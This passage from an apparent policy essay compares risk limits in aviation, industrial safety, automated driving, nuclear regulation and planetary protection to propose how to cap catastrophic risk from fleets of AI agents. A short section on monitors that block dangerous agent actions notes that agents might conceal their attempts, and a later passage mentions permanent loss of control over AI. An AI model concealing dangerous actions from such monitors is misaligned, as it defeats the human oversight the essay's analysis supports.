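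The scheme had to count risk over more than one action to close the first gap, but it still counts risk separately for each group of related actions, such as one customer's dealings with one shop. A company that doubles its number of customers can therefore double its total risk, unless it also limits the sum of the reserves.

### Where 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from

A regulator can limit risk per hour instead of per action. The International Federation of Airworthiness prefers to measure aviation accidents per hour rather than per flight or departure, because it considers time exposed to a risk the measure that relates best to people's lives. For AI agents, a per-hour limit has the further advantage that working faster doesn't raise the permitted hourly risk. If an agent doubles its speed, each action must become twice as safe, whereas a per-action limit would let its hourly risk double.

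Aviation has the best-known hourly limit, one "catastrophic failure condition" per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). A failure condition is a state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, caused by one or more faults. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance to manufacturers of large aircraft, traces the figure to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s.

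The regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly 10% of them to the aircraft's systems. They reasoned that systems in a new design should cause severe accidents at no more than this rate, 10⁻⁷ per hour. The Concorde standard applied that limit to all catastrophic failure conditions together and set no figure for a single one. Checking the total meant analysing every hazard, which proved onerous. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

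10⁻⁶ × 10% ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The figure is thus one share of a risk budget, and it means little without the total and the number of shares. Suppose an AI developer applied it to an agent with 10,000 distinct ways of causing a catastrophe. At 10⁻⁹ per hour each, the total would be 10⁻⁵ per hour, or on average one catastrophe about every 11 years from a single agent running day and night. Nobody has a reliable list of the ways a general-purpose agent could cause a catastrophe, so nobody knows how many shares to divide the budget into. Even within aviation, Europe's regulator plans to extend the figure beyond the aircraft it was meant for, to electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

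The aviation limit doesn't cap the total risk for a whole fleet either. A successful airliner model might have 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 20 years, or 300 million hours in all. Over that time, a failure condition exactly at the limit would have a 26% chance of occurring at least once, and one hundred such conditions would cause 30 accidents on average. Yet the FAA uses 10⁻⁹ to interpret the legal phrase "extremely improbable", which describes a condition that nobody expects to occur in the life of all aircraft of that type. Real aircraft presumably do better because most of their failure conditions are well below the limit.

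They also do better because the number is only part of the standard. With narrow exceptions, the FAA does not allow designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure. A calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur. The FAA also states that its figures are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them since the Concorde programme because the standard as a whole, including backups and engineering judgement, has produced acceptable safety in service, so this record is not evidence for the number alone.

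Aviation also treats design errors differently from worn-out parts. The FAA accepts that testing every state of a complex system may be impossible, so it lets manufacturers use "development assurance", a process of specifying, checking and verifying the design that becomes more rigorous as the possible harm grows. A dangerous tendency in a trained AI model resembles a design error more than a random breakdown. Aviation practice therefore gives a developer little basis for assigning it a probability of 10⁻⁹, and demonstrating such a low probability would also take a great deal of testing.

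### Failures on demand and failures per hour

Some safety equipment sits idle for years and then has to work immediately. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets one scale for safety functions needed at most once a year and another for those needed more often or continuously. Each scale has four "safety integrity levels", and level 4 is the strictest.

| Level | Rarely needed: dangerous failures per demand | Frequently or continuously needed: dangerous failures per hour |
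|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

An emergency relief valve belongs on the first scale. An accident happens only if the pressure rises dangerously and the valve then fails to open. If the pressure does so once in ten years and the valve fails 1 time in 1,000, the plant has an accident about once in 10,000 years. A controller that continuously regulates a burner belongs on the second scale, because its failure can itself start the accident and there is no separate demand to count. The two scales differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the number of hours in a year, so they roughly agree for a function that the plant needs once a year.

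An AI agent that acts all day belongs on the hourly scale, because its own actions can start the harm. A monitor that blocks dangerous actions looks more like the relief valve, but only if the agent rarely attempts them. Suppose a monitor misses 1 in 20,000 dangerous actions, which would put it at level 4 on the first scale. If the agents it monitors attempt 1,000 dangerous actions a day, it misses one every 20 days on average. Estimating how often dangerous actions get through therefore requires both the miss rate and the attempt rate. The miss rate must also be measured on the kinds of attempts that agents make in real use, including any that they try to conceal.

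### Driverless cars

Automated driving is the closest existing case of a regulator setting limits for an AI system that acts continuously. In a footnote to its regulation on fully automated vehicles, the European Commission (2022) suggests a non-binding figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for bringing a system to market. The figure is based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

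The driving figure covers deaths from all causes together, so it isn't directly comparable with aviation's 10⁻⁹, which is 100 times lower but applies to a single failure condition. Aviation's total of 10⁻⁷ for all systems is a closer counterpart, although it counts accidents rather than deaths, and each accident may kill hundreds of people.

The EU has also limited exposure by allowing no more than 1,500 registrations a year for each type of fully automated vehicle under its small-series scheme. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* began to lift this cap, starting with cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. It left the footnote unchanged. The indicative rate would allow about one death every two years from 1,500 ordinary driverless cars that each ran for 3,000 hours a year, and 300 deaths a year from a million such cars.

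This growth may be reasonable for cars, because an hour of automated driving often replaces an hour of human driving, so total deaths need not rise and may fall. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent only if the people or systems it replaces posed a comparable risk of catastrophe. A human technician who maintains one hospital's network could do serious damage there, but could hardly bring down hundreds of hospitals on the same night.

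International vehicle rules now put more weight on the manufacturer's overall safety argument. The United Nations body for vehicle regulation adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must make a safety case that their system poses no unreasonable risk. According to UN News (2026), they also need audited safety management over the system's full life cycle and must keep monitoring its performance on the road. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs described the drafts as relying more on these requirements than on strict pass/fail tests.

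### Choice by choice or in aggregate

The choice of unit is partly a moral question. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, treats an artificial agent as a proxy that makes decisions on behalf of a human. That human could be the user or worker who would otherwise have made that one choice, or a designer or regulator who settles thousands of choices at once. Thoma calls the question of which human the agent represents the moral proxy problem, and shows that the answer can change how the agent should handle risk.

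In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But a designer who sets the policy for 100 independent cases is choosing between saving 100 people for certain and saving 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100, so always choosing the certain rescue looks unreasonable from the designer's position.

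In her second example, a self-driving car has a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian if it stays in its lane and a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car if it changes lanes. Over 100,000 such situations, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200, though a driver facing one such situation might stay in lane to rule out two deaths.

Thoma does not claim that the designer's view should always take priority. Users may feel responsible for what their agents do, and they would have to live with choices they would never have made. People also disagree reasonably about risk, which is a reason not to let a company or government impose one attitude on everyone. These points matter when a user's own safety is at stake, but much less for a catastrophe, because most of the victims would be outsiders who never chose to use the agent. The company also makes one decision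 for all the copies when it chooses their model and permissions, so a catastrophe limit should cover the total risk from all of them.

Thoma also concludes that, from the designer's position, agents should be risk neutral in individual choices and pursue the best expected result. That doesn't carry over to catastrophes, because her argument depends on many independent cases in which good and bad luck even out. Suppose a risky design has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing ten million people, while a safer design is certain to cause 20 deaths a year because it delays some medical work. The risky design kills fewer people on average, 10 a year. The chance that the riskier policy turns out worse shrinks with repetition in Thoma's examples, but here it grows from one in a million after a year to one in 10,000 after a century, and keeps growing for almost 500,000 years. A regulator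 can therefore judge the risk in aggregate and still have good reason to be cautious.

An operator might reply that a one-in-a-billion risk is too small to count. People ignore such risks every day, and if it is reasonable to ignore that risk for one action, it should be reasonable for the next.

This overlooks severity. If each action has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a million people, the expected toll is 0.001 deaths per action, or 2,000 deaths a day for a service that takes two million actions a day.

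The argument also gives different answers depending on what counts as one action. If the operator describes a million actions as a single task, the agents still do exactly the same things, but the task has a risk of about 1 in 1,000, which few people would ignore when a million lives are at stake.

The operator is choosing a policy for billions of actions, so judging each action separately misdescribes the decision. A more careful operator could say that cancelling any one action would hardly change the total, but this is true of every action, so it could be used to excuse a total of any size.

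A similar practice is sensible. No company can examine every action closely, and it can leave some unexamined if their combined risk is only a small part of the total it allows. Suppose that total is one in a million per year, and the company sets aside 1% of it for ten billion routine actions. Their average risk can then be no more than 10⁻¹⁸, a billion times smaller than the risk that the operator wanted to ignore. The company has to choose a total and the period it covers before it can calculate this cut-off.

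## Limits per year, for one system and for all systems together

Nuclear regulators have to limit the risk from reactors that run continuously for decades. They usually measure it per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year.

### Why nuclear regulators use the reactor-year

Yearly limits suit the way engineers calculate the risk. For each fault that could start an accident, they multiply its yearly frequency by the chance that the safety equipment then fails, as in the relief valve example. HSE explains that engineers add up the results for thousands of such sequences to get a yearly figure for the whole reactor, which people can compare with other yearly risks, such as dying in a road accident.

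The goals become stricter as the harm grows. America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a goal of no more than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years. In such an accident the fuel overheats badly, but the containment building may still hold the radioactive material in. For a large release before people nearby can get away, the American objective is 1 in 100,000 a year, according to EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute. Both figures stand in for broader public health goals. EPRI found significant margins between the figures and those goals, so a plant that only just meets the figures should still do much better than the health goals require. The NRC once proposed a further guideline of 1 in a million for any large release, but its staff could not develop it as proposed, according to an NRC (1998) policy paper.

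HSE's 1992 objectives were stricter. An accident that could give the most exposed person a dose of 1,000 millisieverts or more should happen no more than once in a million reactor-years, and a "large release", still far smaller than Chernobyl's, should happen no more than once in 10 million. HSE was much less sure that reactors achieved this. It would say only that the chance of a large release was significantly below 1 in 100,000 a year, which is 100 times its objective.

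Risk limits per reactor-year work partly because a reactor is a stable unit that an operator can't quickly copy or split in two to get a second allowance. An AI "system" could be one copy or 20,000, so a limit per system-year would let a company multiply its permitted risk by relabelling one service as ten. A yearly limit for AI therefore has to name the company or service it applies to and cover all of that company's or service's copies.

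### Twelve months for AI

The twelve-month window suggested by Koessler and colleagues would miss other slow-building harms besides biological weapons. For example, an agent might leave a hidden way into a power company's network that an attacker finds three years later.

Suppose each year of a service's operation creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe three years later. The company will record no risk if it counts only harm that occurs in the same year as the operation that caused it. If it counts harm in the year it occurs, whichever year's operation caused it, the risk will first appear in the fourth year. By then the company will have created three more years of risk, which switching the service off will not remove.

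The remedy is to count all the harm that one year's actions eventually cause. Similarly, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which has taken over nuclear safety from HSE, limits the yearly frequency of accidents that kill 100 or more people. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) counts deaths up to 100 years after the accident toward the 100, since radiation can cause cancer decades later.

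ONR bases this calculation on the British population alone. That would be a poor choice for AI, because an agent can damage a network in any country it can reach. Koessler and colleagues suggest that the limit may need to cover harm anywhere in the world.

### One plant or the whole programme

A limit per reactor-year does not restrict the number of reactors. If 400 reactors, roughly the number operating worldwide, each only just met the American goal for core damage, there would be one core damage accident every 25 years on average.

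Britain first tried to limit the total risk from all the reactors in a programme. In 1988, HSE judged that one "considerable accident" per 10,000 years across the whole programme, meaning one that could eventually kill 100 to 1,000 people, would be just tolerable. HSE compared this figure with other dangers the country had accepted. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. After safety improvements, the industrial plants at Canvey Island had about a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties. HSE thought society could reasonably demand less risk from nuclear power because it had some choice about whether to build reactors.

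The 1992 edition dropped the programme limit and applied a limit to each plant instead. HSE conceded that there "clearly is some maximum" to the number of reactors the country could tolerate, but found that number difficult or impossible to specify. It did not know how risky future designs would be. Competing companies would propose stations one at a time, and the government would have to judge the combined risk very broadly, against whatever benefits it saw in nuclear power.

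HSE's own risk estimates had also risen. In 1988 it had put the risk from 20 modern reactors at about a tenth of Canvey Island's, with little allowance for human error. In 1992, allowing more for human error, it thought a programme of 20 to 50 reactors would pose a risk similar to Canvey Island's. If that means about 1 in 5,000 a year, the programme would have been at twice the 1988 limit. HSE did not give this as a reason for the change, and the estimates were rough, but the example shows how a fixed limit on total risk can become awkward when risk estimates rise.

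ONR now considers a site's risk unacceptable if the yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people is above 1 in 100,000. Ten sites at exactly that level would together reach HSE's old national limit, and an eleventh would exceed it. Real sites may be well below that level, but there is no longer a national limit to keep the total from growing.

HSE's approach was defensible for reactors because each one takes years to build and needs a licence, so the government has many chances to consider whether it already has enough. An AI company can add 10,000 copies in an afternoon without anyone's approval. If the limit applies only to each system, the total risk may pass any tolerable level without a regulator ever having the chance to refuse more copies.

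### Dividing a yearly total among developers

A regulator that sets one total risk limit for society has to divide it. Suppose four developers run agents that together carry out 100 billion consequential actions a year, and the regulator allows a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that any of these agents causes an event that kills 1,000 people or more. That number is Britain's from 1988, used here only to make the arithmetic concrete. For convenience, we can treat the total as 100 units of one in a million each.

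| Developer | Actions a year | Units if shares are equal | Units if shares follow use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 billion | 25 | 60 |
| B | 25 billion | 25 | 25 |
| C | 10 billion | 25 | 10 |
| D | 5 billion | 25 | 5 |

Equal shares allow D's actions to be 12 times as risky as A's. Shares based on use hold every developer to the same average risk of 10⁻¹⁵ per action. Developers could also buy and sell units, whatever share each starts with. The schemes differ most when the market changes.

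| Change | Equal shares | Shares by use | Tradable shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth developer adds 10 billion actions | Every existing share falls from 25 units to 20 | The newcomer gets 9 units, and every other share falls by 9% | The newcomer buys units from the others |
| Only D's use grows tenfold | D keeps 25 units and has to make each action ten times safer | D's share rises from 5 units to 34, and A's falls from 60 to 41 | D buys units or makes its actions safer |
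| Everyone's use grows tenfold | Shares stay the same, and the average action has to become ten times safer | Shares stay the same, and the average action has to become ten times safer | The total stays the same, and units probably become more expensive |

Equal shares reward companies for splitting up, since two subsidiaries would get two shares. Shares based on use reward companies for running more actions, even pointless ones, and force cautious developers to lower their risk when others grow. When D grows tenfold, A has to cut its risk by 31% although it has changed nothing.

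Trading avoids both problems once the regulator has handed out the first units, and it reduces risk where doing so costs least. If A can remove one unit of risk for $1 million and D would have to spend $8 million, both gain when D pays A $3 million for a unit. But existing developers could refuse to sell to a newcomer. A more serious problem is that no instrument can measure the risk. American power stations could trade sulphur dioxide permits because instruments in their chimneys measured what they emitted. An AI developer that underestimates its risk will appear to have spare units, and if it sells them, the buyer can add real risk without any matching reduction by the seller.

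Until risk estimates improve, it would probably be safer for the regulator to allocate the units itself and reserve some for newcomers. A developer that wanted to grow would first have to show that it had lowered its risk per action.

Each developer then has to divide its share among its models and copies. Suppose A gives 40 of its 60 units to one model and runs 8,000 copies of it. Each copy can have a risk of up to 5 in a billion a year, which keeps the model within its 40 units even if copies fail together because of a shared flaw.

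Adding up the copies' separate risks leaves out accidents caused by interactions between different developers' systems. For example, one company's agent might send a faulty instruction that another company's agent carries out, when neither agent would have caused harm alone. The regulator should therefore reserve part of the total yearly limit for these accidents.

ONR's rules contain a precedent for keeping a reserve. The tolerable risk of death for a nuclear worker is 1 in 1,000 a year. Routine radiation at the legal dose limit accounts for 0.8 in 1,000, which leaves 0.2 in 1,000 for accidents. ONR set the accident limit at half of that, 0.1 in 1,000, to allow for the difficulty of estimating workers' risks. It will consider a different split if the operator can justify one, for example when routine doses are very low.

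ONR also sets nested limits for fault sequences, facilities and whole sites, but none for anything larger than a site. A single sequence of faults can account for no more than a tenth of the accident frequency allowed for a facility. A facility that just meets its limits poses a risk of about 2 in 100,000 a year to a person living just outside the site. The limit for the whole site is 10 in 100,000, which allows five such facilities.

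Above that level, ONR relies on judgement. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) lists the balance of risk between sites and companies among the "strategic factors" the regulator may weigh. ONR does not expect an operator to be responsible for risks outside its control. Stopping work at one site can increase the risk at another, and the same could happen with AI if a ban on one service led its customers to switch to a more dangerous one.

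A national regulator can divide only the risk that it controls. HSE left French reactors out of its calculations, although an accident at some of them could have affected southern England. This gap could be much larger for AI, since a foreign developer's agents can work on domestic networks without having any units. A country could subtract an estimate of the foreign risk before dividing the rest, but if the foreign risk alone exceeded the total limit, only an international agreement could keep the risk within it.

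### Letting the permitted rate fall as use grows

If the total risk is fixed, the permitted risk per action or per hour has to fall as use grows. European air traffic control offers a precedent. A European strategy called for the number of accidents to which air traffic management directly contributes not to rise as traffic grew. To support it, Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic control, set a maximum in 2001 of 1.55 such accidents per 100 million flight hours.

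Air traffic takes many years to double, so engineers have time to improve the system. The use of an AI service might grow tenfold in a year, and its safety may not improve as quickly. In that case, the cap on total risk would also limit growth. Companies would object, but this is the purpose of the cap. A regulator that wanted to allow faster growth would have to raise the cap openly and defend the higher figure.

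If the regulator calculates the permitted risk per action from last quarter's use, and use doubles every quarter, developers can comply with the rule while creating twice the intended risk. It would be better to use a forecast, and to require a developer that outgrows its forecast to stop adding copies until the regulator recalculates the limit.

### What an annual average hides

A service can meet a yearly limit and still be far more dangerous than usual for a few days. Suppose the limit for one service is 10 in a million a year, and its usual hazard rate is 2 in a million a year. Once a year the company moves its customers to new software, and for three days the agents have administrator access to everything, which raises the hazard rate to 500 in a million a year. Three days at that rate add about 4 in a million, so the yearly total is about 6 in a million. That is within the limit, but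 about two-thirds of the year's risk falls in those three days, which are less than 1% of the year.

The public faces the same yearly risk however it is spread, as the company could point out, but only if the work ends on time. If the three days become eight, the total exceeds the limit. A short dangerous period is also often the easiest time to reduce risk. For example, engineers could approve every change for three days, which they couldn't do all year. A company that looks only at the average has no reason to notice this opportunity.

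In 1996, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety recommended that the agency consider how to treat temporary changes in risk from changes in a plant's configuration, such as taking a back-up pump out of service. The American maintenance rule now requires operators to assess and manage the added risk before they begin maintenance. Under industry guidance for the rule, operators should think carefully before choosing a configuration in which the rate of core damage exceeds 1 in 1,000 a year, even briefly. They should also not normally choose one that adds more than 1 in 100,000 to the chance of core damage over the time it lasts. At a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, a plant would reach a 1 in 100,000 chance of core damage in about four days.

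A 2026 consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* puts less weight on numbers. It accepts that periods of heightened risk are sometimes unavoidable, and that the risk may exceed the yearly level for a limited time. But the operator has to justify each period, and can't do so solely by pointing out that it is short or by averaging the risk over a longer one. The operator should be able to reverse the work if something goes wrong, and may need a live model that estimates the risk from the plant's actual state. The draft also tells inspectors to be cautious when an operator repeatedly extends the period because the work is unfinished.

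These precautions should allow some temporary increases in risk. ONR's 2024 document allows risk to rise for a while when this is necessary to reach a much lower level later, provided the operator stays in control of the hazard. Replacing a flawed model might be such a case if the old and new agents have to run side by side for a week.

For an AI service, the yearly budget therefore also needs a limit on the hazard rate at any moment. The budget should apply to every rolling 12-month period rather than to each calendar year. Otherwise, a company could use one year's budget in December and the next in January, creating two years' worth of risk in two months.

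### Marginal risk and rising baselines

Limits on marginal risk can fail in a different way, because the increases they allow can accumulate. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that someone carries out a cyberattack that kills 1,000 people or more. A rule allows each new AI model to raise that chance by at most 0.01 percentage points, compared with the models already available. Four developers release three models a year each, and every model uses its full allowance. After five years they have released 60 models and the yearly chance has risen from 0.1% to 0.7%, although every release complied with the rule.

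A limit on the percentage increase would be even worse. If each model could raise the existing risk by a tenth, 60 models would multiply it by about 300, to 30% a year. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in absolute terms because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

Fixing the baseline at the level of risk without any AI would stop this increase if all developers shared one allowance. But that baseline gets harder to estimate each year, because criminals and defenders both increasingly depend on AI and nobody can observe what they would have done without it.

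Two developers can also each claim to add no risk when together they have tripled it. Suppose that either company's model would raise the yearly chance of the attack from 0.1% to 0.3%, and that having both available is no worse than having one. Each company can then correctly say that withdrawing its own model would not reduce the risk while the other remains. Koessler and colleagues see a similar danger if companies take account of models that they expect their competitors to release, because each could use the others' expected recklessness to justify its own.

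The companies' argument has some merit when a regulator is deciding about one release, because blocking a model that gives attackers no new help would sacrifice its benefits and prevent little harm. But the argument cannot justify the combined risk, which only a rule that binds both companies can reduce. A regulator could use marginal risk to compare individual releases while keeping a running estimate of the total. Once the total reached its limit, developers would have to withdraw an older model or make it safer before releasing a new one that added any risk.

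## Limits over a whole lifetime

A yearly limit allows the same probability of catastrophe each year, however long a system has already run. A service that just meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year therefore has a cumulative probability of catastrophe that keeps rising for as long as it runs. A lifetime limit caps that cumulative probability.

### Catastrophes that can happen only once

Limiting the yearly rate makes sense for accidents that society can recover from. If a network failure killed a thousand people, engineers would repair the network and regulators would change the rules, probably making the next failure less likely. After human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems, nobody could make such corrections. Such a catastrophe could happen at most once, and a low yearly rate is not enough if it is still almost certain to happen eventually. The case for a lifetime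 limit is therefore strongest for irreversible catastrophes.

Taleb, Read and colleagues call such an outcome "ruin", a term from gambling and insurance, in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). A gambler who loses everything can't place the next bet, however good it is. They argue that a tiny risk of ruin may look reasonable as a one-off, but once the gambler has survived it, the same reasoning will justify another. Anyone who keeps taking such risks will eventually be ruined with probability 1. They conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

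Repeated exposure to a small risk of ruin makes ruin certain only if the exposures continue without end and the risks do not fall fast enough for their sum to be finite. Someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 risk ten times and then stops has a total risk of about 1 in 1,000. The way risk accumulates is a good reason to cap the total risk, but it doesn't show that the first exposure is as bad as ruin.

Taleb and colleagues argue that harm lasting forever is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. On this view, a 1 in 10 chance of extinction and a 1 in a trillion chance would both have infinite expected harm, so a regulator would have no reason to prefer the second. The regulator also couldn't use the argument to decide whether to refuse a technology when refusing it carries some risk of extinction too, for example because the technology might stop a pandemic.

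Toby Ord, the philosopher who proposed the constant-hazard model of agents' task failures, makes a similar case without infinities. In *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in the essay *what is existential security*, he calls for a "strict risk budget over our entire future". If the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, stayed at 1% a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, a twentieth of the time it has already survived. But if the risk fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, humanity would have a more than 90% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe.

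Ord thinks this decline in risk may not require ever greater effort. Institutions and knowledge built now can reduce risk in many later centuries, and there may be only a limited number of dangerous technologies left to discover. The first reason also applies to an AI service, because a company that removes a dangerous permission benefits every year afterwards. The second is less reassuring, because each new model may bring new abilities that create new ways to cause a catastrophe.

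The essay points out that yearly risk doesn't have to fall forever to stay within a lifetime limit, as long as it is low enough and the future has a known maximum length. If humanity could last at most a trillion years, a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year would add up to about 1%.

### Would such a rule forbid almost everything?

Taleb and colleagues apply their precautionary rule only to harm that could spread through a whole system. Critics object that nothing is ever completely safe, and that a rule against repeated risk would stop people from crossing the road. Taleb and colleagues answer that pedestrians look before they cross and, more importantly, that one pedestrian's death doesn't spread to everyone else. They exempt vaccines, and also small-scale nuclear power, because its accidents are well studied and their effects are far from global, but not genetically modified crops,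 which can spread and cross with wild plants.

An agent that maintains one hospital's network and can't reach any other would probably be exempt too, but twenty thousand copies that share its flaws and have access to electricity suppliers might not be. A company could gradually lose the exemption by adding customers and permissions, without changing the model. Taleb and colleagues recommend barriers that stop a shock from spreading, which for agents could mean separate networks and passwords for each customer.

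This answers the objection about crossing the road, but not a harder version of it. Where harm could spread, the rule forbids any activity with a genuine risk of ruin, and no test can show that a risk is exactly zero. Taleb and colleagues accept that some risks are "practically of probability zero", because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations, but they don't say how low a probability has to be to qualify.

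A long record of survival can only show that a risk is below some level. Humanity has survived natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions for about 2,000 centuries. Even if we treat that as a fair sample, we can be 95% confident only that the natural risk of extinction is below about 1 in 670 a century. In an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, Ord estimated the natural risk at around 1 in 10,000 a century. At that rate, the cumulative probability of extinction would reach 63% after 10,000 centuries even if nobody ever built another machine, so a rule that rejected every constant risk would rule out every available future.

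A limit on the total risk avoids this problem because it permits small risks as long as their sum stays within the limit. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, an activity with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe uses a millionth of it, and a regulator can reasonably allow it. The regulator would still have to stop a company that wanted to repeat the activity ten million times.

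### Lifetime limits already in use

Scientists set a budget like this for Mars. They wanted to search the planet for life before microbes from Earth contaminated it, and contamination might be impossible to undo. In 1969 the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, agreed that the probability of contaminating a planet should be no more than 1 in 1,000 over the whole "period of biological exploration". According to the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006), each spacefaring nation received a fraction of this total. A 1967 forecast put the number of flights towards Mars by 2000 at 64. If the total had been divided equally among them, each flight would have been allowed a risk of about 1 in 64,000.

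COSPAR at one point took the period of exploration to be the 20 years from 1968 to 1988, but agencies were still sending spacecraft to Mars long afterwards. The time limits now start again with each mission, so they do not cap the total risk from all missions. NASA requires an orbiter to keep its chance of hitting Mars below a set limit for 20 years after launch, and then to have a 95% chance of staying in orbit until year 50.

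The calculation was also uncertain. Engineers multiplied the number of microbes on board by the chances that a microbe would survive sterilization and the flight, reach the surface, escape from the spacecraft and grow. Between 1964 and 1978, estimates of the chance of growth varied by up to ten orders of magnitude.

The National Academies' 1992 *Assessment of the 1978 Report* used an example to argue for abandoning the method. With a 1 in 10 billion chance of growth, a spacecraft could carry almost 100 billion microbes and still have no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating Mars. If the growth estimate were ten orders of magnitude too low, the limit would be about ten microbes. COSPAR had already moved away from such calculations in 1984, when it began sorting missions by destination and type into categories, each with its own precautions. AI developers rely on capability thresholds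 for much the same reason.

A later proposal for Jupiter's moon Europa, quoted by the National Research Council, would require each mission to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating its ocean "at any time in the future". The limit covers contamination that happens long after a mission ends, but it doesn't restrict the number of missions. Ten missions at the limit would together have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating the ocean.

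American criteria for nuclear weapons, which date from 1968, also combine a lifetime limit with a limit per event. In normal conditions, the chance that a faulty component causes an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or an aircraft crash, the chance of a detonation must not exceed one in a million per accident. The United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons at the time, so the first criterion would have allowed a total risk of about 3 in 100,000 across the stockpile. The second criterion, like the FAA's limit per launch, does not limit the total risk from repeated events.

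The American code for highway bridges sets a target probability of about 2.3 in 10,000 that a main structural member will prove too weak for its load during a 75-year design life, or about 3 in a million per year on average. But owners can keep a bridge open longer than that. If it stays open for another 75 years at the same hazard rate, its cumulative probability of failure doubles, and corrosion may raise it further.

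Rules for radioactive waste cover much longer periods. One American standard, which applies to a deep repository in New Mexico, limits how much radioactive material may escape over 10,000 years. The chance of exceeding that amount has to be below 1 in 10, and the chance of exceeding ten times that amount below 1 in 1,000. For the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the Environmental Protection Agency first set a limit for 10,000 years, but a court struck down that cut-off in 2004 because scientific advisers had recommended looking much further ahead. The revised rule of 2008 covers a million years and limits the dose to a nearby resident to 0.15 millisieverts a year for the first 10,000 years and 1 millisievert a year after that.

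A repository is designed to stay safe after people stop maintaining it, but an AI service depends on people to monitor it, fix its faults and keep attackers out. Forecasting its risk therefore means forecasting how well they will do this. Nobody could credibly forecast that for 10,000 years, and probably not for 50.

### Spending a total of 1 in 1,000

Once a regulator has set a total risk, someone has to decide how much of it the service can use each year. Equal shares are the obvious choice if the service has an end date, but without one each year's share would be zero. For example, a total of 1 in 1,000 allows a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year for ten years, 1 in 100,000 a year for a century, or 1 in 1,000,000 a year for a thousand years.

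*CENTRY* sets an allowed probability, δ, that the risk from any of its three components (data, hardware and model) exceeds that component's limit during T steps. It divides δ equally across components and steps, so each component gets a share of δ/(3T) at each step. If δ is 1 in 1,000, each share is 1 in 300,000 for 100 steps and 1 in 3 billion for a million steps. Exceeding a limit is not itself a catastrophe, but the shares of a catastrophe budget divided this way would shrink at the same rate.

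Measurement error uses up the budget even sooner. *CENTRY*'s guarantee holds only if each share is at least as large as the possible error in the monitor's probability estimates. If those estimates could be too low by one in a million, a δ of 1 in 1,000 would cover at most 333 steps. The network-maintenance service from the first example takes 333 actions in about 14 seconds.

A total can cover an endless future only if the yearly shares shrink and have a finite sum. The table compares an equal split over a century with three rules that meet this condition. Under the third rule, the share in year n is the total divided by n(n + 1), so the service gets half of the total in the first year, a sixth in the second and a twelfth in the third.

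| Rule for spending 1 in 1,000 | Year 1 | Year 10 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for 100 years | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000, then nothing |
| Share falls by 10% a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 340 million |
| Total divided by n(n + 1) | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Share halves every year | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10³³ |

Halving the allowed risk each year soon becomes absurdly strict, with less than a one in a trillion chance of catastrophe allowed in year 30. Of the three rules that continue indefinitely, the n(n + 1) rule is the least demanding in year 100, but it still requires the service to be 55 times safer in its tenth year than in its first, and about 5,000 times safer in its hundredth. At two million actions a day, the average risk per action would have to fall from about 7 × 10⁻¹³ in the first year to 1.2 ×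 10⁻¹⁴ in the tenth.

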